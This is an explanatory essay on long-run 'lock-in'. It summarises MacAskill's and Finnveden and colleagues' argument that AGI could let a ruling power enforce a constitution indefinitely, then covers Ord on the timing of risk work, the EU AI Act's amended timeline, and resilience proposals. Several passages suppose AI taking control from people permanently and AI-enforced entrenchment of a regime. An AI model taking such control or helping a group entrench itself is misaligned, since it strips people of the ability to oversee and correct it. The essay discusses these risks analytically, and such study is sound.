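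Economists judge lock-in only by how hard a state is to leave. QWERTY is locked in by that standard, but nobody can say what people will write with in a thousand years. Long-run lock-in can happen without the world settling into a fixed state. For example, if groups of settlers left Earth in different directions and traveled too far apart to coordinate again, each society might keep changing, but they could no longer form a single government.

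The definition also covers rulers who could change their society but never will. In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord defined lock-in as key aspects of civilisation's future becoming almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues object that this depends on who would make the change, which is hard to settle if a government has designed its AI officials to dislike reform. Their definition avoids this problem, but it puts a rash dictatorship in the same category as a society that has debated its values for centuries and is unlikely to change them. *What is lock-in* collects other definitions, which require either a property that will very probably last for a very long time or a single world authority whose values never change.

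### MacAskill's argument

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill argues that events this century could have extremely lasting effects. He is responding to the view that the effects of anything people do now will eventually "wash out", with human extinction as the one exception.

The argument starts with why societies have changed so much in the past. Rulers die, and they can neither determine the next generation's values nor build institutions that reliably carry out their wishes. Inventions, natural disasters, rebellions and foreign powers disrupt what they leave behind. Finnveden and colleagues note that Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because Germany lost a war, and that Japan had almost completely given up guns until an American fleet arrived in 1853.

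A dictator's death may matter less than it seems to. An analysis by Anders Sandberg, which Finnveden and colleagues cite, indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age. But the economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, could remove many of these sources of change at once. Finnveden and colleagues use the term for AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. Such a system would not age, and copies of it could replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a ruler now needs. Whoever designed new minds could choose their values. A government that dominated the world would have no foreign rivals, and once people had discovered nearly everything, inventions would stop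 upsetting the balance of power.

MacAskill expects somebody to use these powers, because rulers have often tried to preserve their position or their ideology. In the thirteenth century, Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. If AI makes society change extremely fast, even leaders who only want to stay in office for the next few years may build surveillance systems that would serve them for much longer.

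All this could happen fairly soon. When MacAskill wrote, the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of AGI by 2045, under one definition of AGI, at 77%. MacAskill thinks advanced AI would more likely than not cause explosive technological progress, so that many of the other technologies would arrive within years or decades.

MacAskill estimates that the variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than extinction or AI taking power from people. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes spread around their average. As an invented example, suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, both equally likely, and this century's events will move the chance of the good outcome to either 79% or 21%. The variance then falls by a third, from 2,500 to about 1,660. In this example, the century's events would settle much of how the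 future goes, but the less likely outcome would still have about a one-in-five chance.

MacAskill offers the figure as a personal view, without a calculation. It also measures how much events will determine, which could be far more than anyone can deliberately influence.

People who wanted to entrench themselves could do it in stages. MacAskill describes leaders who can secure their power for 10 years, use those years to secure another 20, and use those to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

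Suppose each stage of a regime's rule lasts twice as long as the one before, and the regime has a 10% chance of failing in each. Its chance of surviving ten stages, or about 10,000 years, is only 35%, and that chance keeps falling towards zero as more stages pass. If the risk instead starts at 10% and halves at every stage, the regime has an 81% chance of lasting forever. For the regime to have a chance of lasting forever, its yearly risk of failing must therefore fall faster than the stages lengthen.

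### How AI could enforce a constitution

MacAskill takes the central mechanism from *AGI and Lock-in*. In this scenario, one government or alliance dominates the world and wants to preserve a constitution forever. It first trains an AGI that understands the constitution and aims to enforce it. It then designs all military and police AI systems to obey the constitution, refer disputes to the AGI, and stop anyone from building forces that would not obey. It stores copies of the AGI's weights in several places and, as the working systems learn from experience, reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to questioning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton about the American constitution.

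Two countries could use the same method to enforce a treaty. Each would need to verify that the other's military and police systems followed the treaty, which would require knowing much more about how to read an AI's weights.

Storing the original accurately is fairly easy. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of having a particular digit wrong. Taking the majority of three copies reduces the chance of an error to about 1 in 3,400, and using five copies reduces it to about 1 in 100,000. The errors have to be independent, so the copies must be far enough apart that one earthquake cannot destroy them all. Exact copying also avoids the fading that usually occurs when a trait passes from one model generation to the next through training.

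Keeping the enforcer's goals stable is harder, because it must keep learning about a changing world. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden and colleagues suggest consulting freshly reset copies on important decisions and letting many copies vote. Voting removes random errors but not mistakes that all copies share, and copies of one system would probably share many. A reset copy also knows nothing about events since its makers stored it, so whoever briefs it could mislead it. Finnveden and colleagues propose briefing several copies in different ways and having them discuss the answer. A very cautious institution could go further and forbid any reasoning that might change its values, or even halt technological progress.

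Finnveden and colleagues consider their arguments about storing information and fighting off threats solid, but they are less certain that an AGI's goals would stay the same. Leaving aside encounters with aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. Their claim is about feasibility, and they say much less about whether anyone would do it. They see getting rival powers to agree as a much larger obstacle than the cost.

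The mechanism also depends on people learning how to give an AGI the goals they intend. If they fail but keep building more capable systems, Finnveden and colleagues expect AI to take control from people permanently, so this weakness in the argument is little reassurance. Other supporters of the general idea have been less confident about the details. *Weak point in most important century lock-in*, a post by a writer who thinks this may be the most important century in history, calls the writer's own main discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy".

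### Whether the effects would wash out

People who think most effects fade over time usually make an exception for extinction. MacAskill replies that extinction is less exceptional than it looks. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not develop a civilisation. If none did, there would be roughly an even chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. Together, these estimates imply about a three-in-four chance that another civilisation would replace ours. For someone who considers all civilisations equally good, preventing human extinction would then be only a quarter as valuable as it first seemed.

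An AI takeover raises the same difficulty, since an AI civilisation would probably carry on afterwards. Anyone who thinks a takeover would be bad in the long run already judges some civilisations to be better than others. MacAskill sees no strong reason to make that judgement about AI while refusing to make it about, say, American or Chinese dominance. This is a good reply to people who make only the first judgement, but a more thorough sceptic could also drop the exceptions for extinction and AI takeover.

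Lasting effects also require a fairly safe future. Thorstad (2022) argues in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that high estimates of existential risk, meaning risks to humanity's survival or development, tend to weaken the case for reducing it. For example, if civilisation has a 20% chance of ending in every century, lowering this century's risk by one percentage point adds an average of only 0.05 centuries to its future. If the chance is 1% in every century, the same reduction adds an average of one century.

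By the same arithmetic, an AI-enforced constitution with a 20% chance of being overthrown each century would last about five centuries on average. That is a long time for a constitution but a tiny part of the future MacAskill has in mind. The argument therefore holds only if an extraordinarily stable period follows this unsettled one.

Early choices could also matter little because people would reach the same outcome anyway. Finnveden and colleagues allow that most people might come to fairly similar views about what is good if they thought for long enough. History would then resemble Page's urn of maroon and brown balls, which fills with brown whichever balls are drawn first. Perhaps hardly anybody would choose to build an institution that they could not later change, either.

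### Whether anyone could recognise the right choice

Making a good outcome last requires knowing which outcome is good. MacAskill suggests that the founders of the United States may already have shaped the very long-term future. The liberal values in their constitution have survived, in modified form, for more than two centuries, and could last far longer if the United States led the development of AGI and built those values into institutions enforced by AI.

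The American founders could not have foreseen AGI, and they made serious mistakes. Their constitution prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808. Later generations abolished slavery, but it took a civil war and a constitutional amendment. An AGI that enforced the founders' original intentions might have made this correction impossible.

If a mistake would be permanent, people have a very strong reason to act early only if they can recognise the better option. This favours early measures that keep choices open. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that resists all change except through processes people have approved, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Such an institution would itself be a form of long-run lock-in, because it would have to stop others from closing off those choices.

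Countries could also give an AI-enforced treaty an expiry date. That would help only if the leaders who signed it did not use the time before it expired to entrench themselves and then extend the treaty.

### Which work gains from being early

The best time to act also depends on the kind of work. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord starts with a reason to wait, which is that people are "nearsighted" about the future, so work on a distant threat may address the wrong problem. A researcher might spend a decade making self-improving AI safer, then learn that the important danger came from something else or that ordinary AI research would have solved the problem anyway.

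Some work is nevertheless more valuable early. A group heading in the wrong direction loses less if it finds out sooner. Training people and making an organisation more efficient bring benefits for longer if done early. Recruitment can multiply effort, and Ord thinks an hour spent building a movement at the start could well produce a hundred hours of work later. But growing too fast can change a movement's values or cause it to collapse.

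Research that must be done in a long sequence of steps may also need to start early, because adding more people at the end cannot fully make up for the lost years. Ord is least sure of this reason, since the business examples of such delays cover only a couple of years.

Ord thinks it plausible that research on a specific risk was worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later, while work on growing the field or setting its direction was worth ten times as much in 2014 as later. He makes exceptions for early research that showed whether a risk was credible or attracted academics to the field. Money, political influence and trained people are comparatively safe early investments because they can be redirected as knowledge improves.

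This advice depends on how much time is left. Ord cited a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate gave an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, then 26 years away. If effort spent on recruitment grows by 10% a year, one hour becomes about 12 over 26 years, but only about four over the 14 years from 2026 to 2040, and 1.3 if human-level AI is three years away. Researchers can also now study capable AI systems directly, which makes them less nearsighted. Much of the safety research that was premature in 2014 may therefore be timely now.

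In *Broad Timelines*, Ord emphasises that nobody knows how many years remain before AI transforms the world. He thinks this uncertainty matters most for how people divide the work. Some might sensibly prepare for the change to come within a few years, while others build skills and institutions that would be useful only if it takes longer.

### The EU AI Act as a test of early legislation

The European Union legislated early. Its AI Act, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page calls the first comprehensive legal framework on AI, sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans some, such as social scoring, and sets requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applications or deciding who gets a loan.

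The Commission proposed the law in 2021, the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note that it updated in October 2026, the Parliament and the Council of national governments later added a chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT. The final text appeared in July 2024. Less than two years later, lawmakers amended it through a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The main dates are now:

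| Rules | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | February 2025 | No change |
| Duties of companies that provide general-purpose models | August 2025 | No change |
| Enforcement of those duties | August 2026 | No change |
| High-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts | August 2027 | August 2028 |
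| Ban on AI that creates sexual images of people without consent, or images of child abuse | Not in the original law | December 2026 |

Brussels became the world's top AI regulator when the EU began enforcing its rules on AI models on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that national authorities began enforcing other parts of the law on the same day.

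Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules partly because the technical standards were not ready. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the part of the law that the standard covers. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in May 2023, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament note, the first standard appeared in October 2026, more than three years after the request, and the others were still in preparation. By then the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models, and it pointed companies to a code of practice that does not carry the same presumption.

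Lawmakers who write binding rules of this kind assume that they can identify dangerous uses in advance, and that those uses will later be harder to change than the law. The missing chapter in the 2021 proposal counts against the first assumption. But the law has been easier to change than a railway gauge. EUbusiness's *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council gave the amendment final approval on 29 June 2026, and the new ban took effect about five months later. Lawmakers could respond fairly quickly to a harm they had left out of the original law.

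They changed the Act's basic design much less. The amendment exempted machinery from direct application of the Act and added a way to resolve overlaps with other product laws, but it kept the risk categories. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes more cosmetic than real in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and complains that Brussels only gained more time. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* attributes the revision to a growing political debate about innovation, competitiveness and public protection. The Act's first years suggest that an early law can be easy to postpone but hard to redesign, because so many institutions have to agree on a new structure.

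The postponement also meant that companies that had prepared for the original date spent money earlier than they had to, and that people who apply for jobs or loans have to wait longer for the law's protection. Nobody can yet tell whether the high-risk rules make AI safer, because the rules have not yet taken effect.

### Waiting, building capacity and resilience

Governments could wait for more evidence to avoid regulating the wrong uses of AI, but that evidence might arrive after AI has become too expensive to remove or change. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives some reason for patience. It compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly, rather than with a separate, superintelligent species. If organisations take a long time to rebuild their work around AI, governments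 have longer to learn from the first ones that do.

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is rapidly becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to protect against the risks. If a water company's staff forget how to run the system without AI, replacing a faulty model will also mean retraining the staff.

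In *Radical Optionality*, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock propose preparing to regulate before deciding what to regulate. They want AI companies to report information to governments, employees who disclose dangers to be protected, and governments to be able to test models before release. Agencies would also be able to update legal definitions faster than parliaments can amend laws, which would make the rules easier to change. The proposal requires less knowledge than a binding rule because officials don't have to predict which use of AI will cause harm.

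The proposal assumes that a regulator takes so long to build that a government waiting for clear evidence will be unable to act on it. Europe took three years to produce its first AI standard, which supports this assumption. In Ord's terms, a competent agency is both a lasting improvement and a resource that people can redirect, so building one benefits from an early start.

Winter and Bullock say their measures would impose only negligible burdens on companies, and that taxpayers would bear most of the cost. That seems optimistic for mandatory testing, which could delay a release. They also argue that, with so much at stake, almost anything that slightly improves the odds of a good transition is worth its cost. A government can't use this argument to choose between measures when it doesn't know which ones improve the odds.

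A government that knows what every AI company is doing is better able to prevent a catastrophe, but also better able to seize control of the technology. If MacAskill is right that leaders may use temporary emergency powers to entrench themselves, government agencies need courts and legislatures that can limit them, and those limits also take time to build.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) put more weight on resilience, roughly the ability to limit damage and recover when something goes wrong. They expect AI to improve quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they consider making models safe only one of many defences, and they call resilience the most neglected.

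Resilience requires relatively little foresight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a water company pays 2 a year to keep manual controls and staff who can use them. A failure of its AI system would cost 100 without this backup and 20 with it. The backup is worth having if the yearly chance of a failure is above 2.5%, whether the cause is an attack, a software fault or a model that misbehaves. The backup also keeps switching costs low, because the company can turn the AI off while it looks for a better one.

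Kapoor and colleagues favour some changes to institutions. They criticise resistance to self-driving cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers, and want governments to consider whether clinical trials could become faster as AI speeds up drug discovery. They think the speed at which people and organisations change limits AI's effects more than the technology does.

Kapoor and colleagues therefore disagree with MacAskill about how much time there is to adapt. MacAskill expects that a small lead in AI could soon give one country or alliance a decisive advantage. Kapoor and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But in their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected papers written by leading AI agents. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

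If MacAskill's faster scenario is right, resilience has to include preventing any one group from gaining lasting control of the most powerful AI. A water company can restore service after a failure because it still controls its pumps, but people who had lost control of the army and the courts to an AI-enforced regime would have no comparable way to recover.
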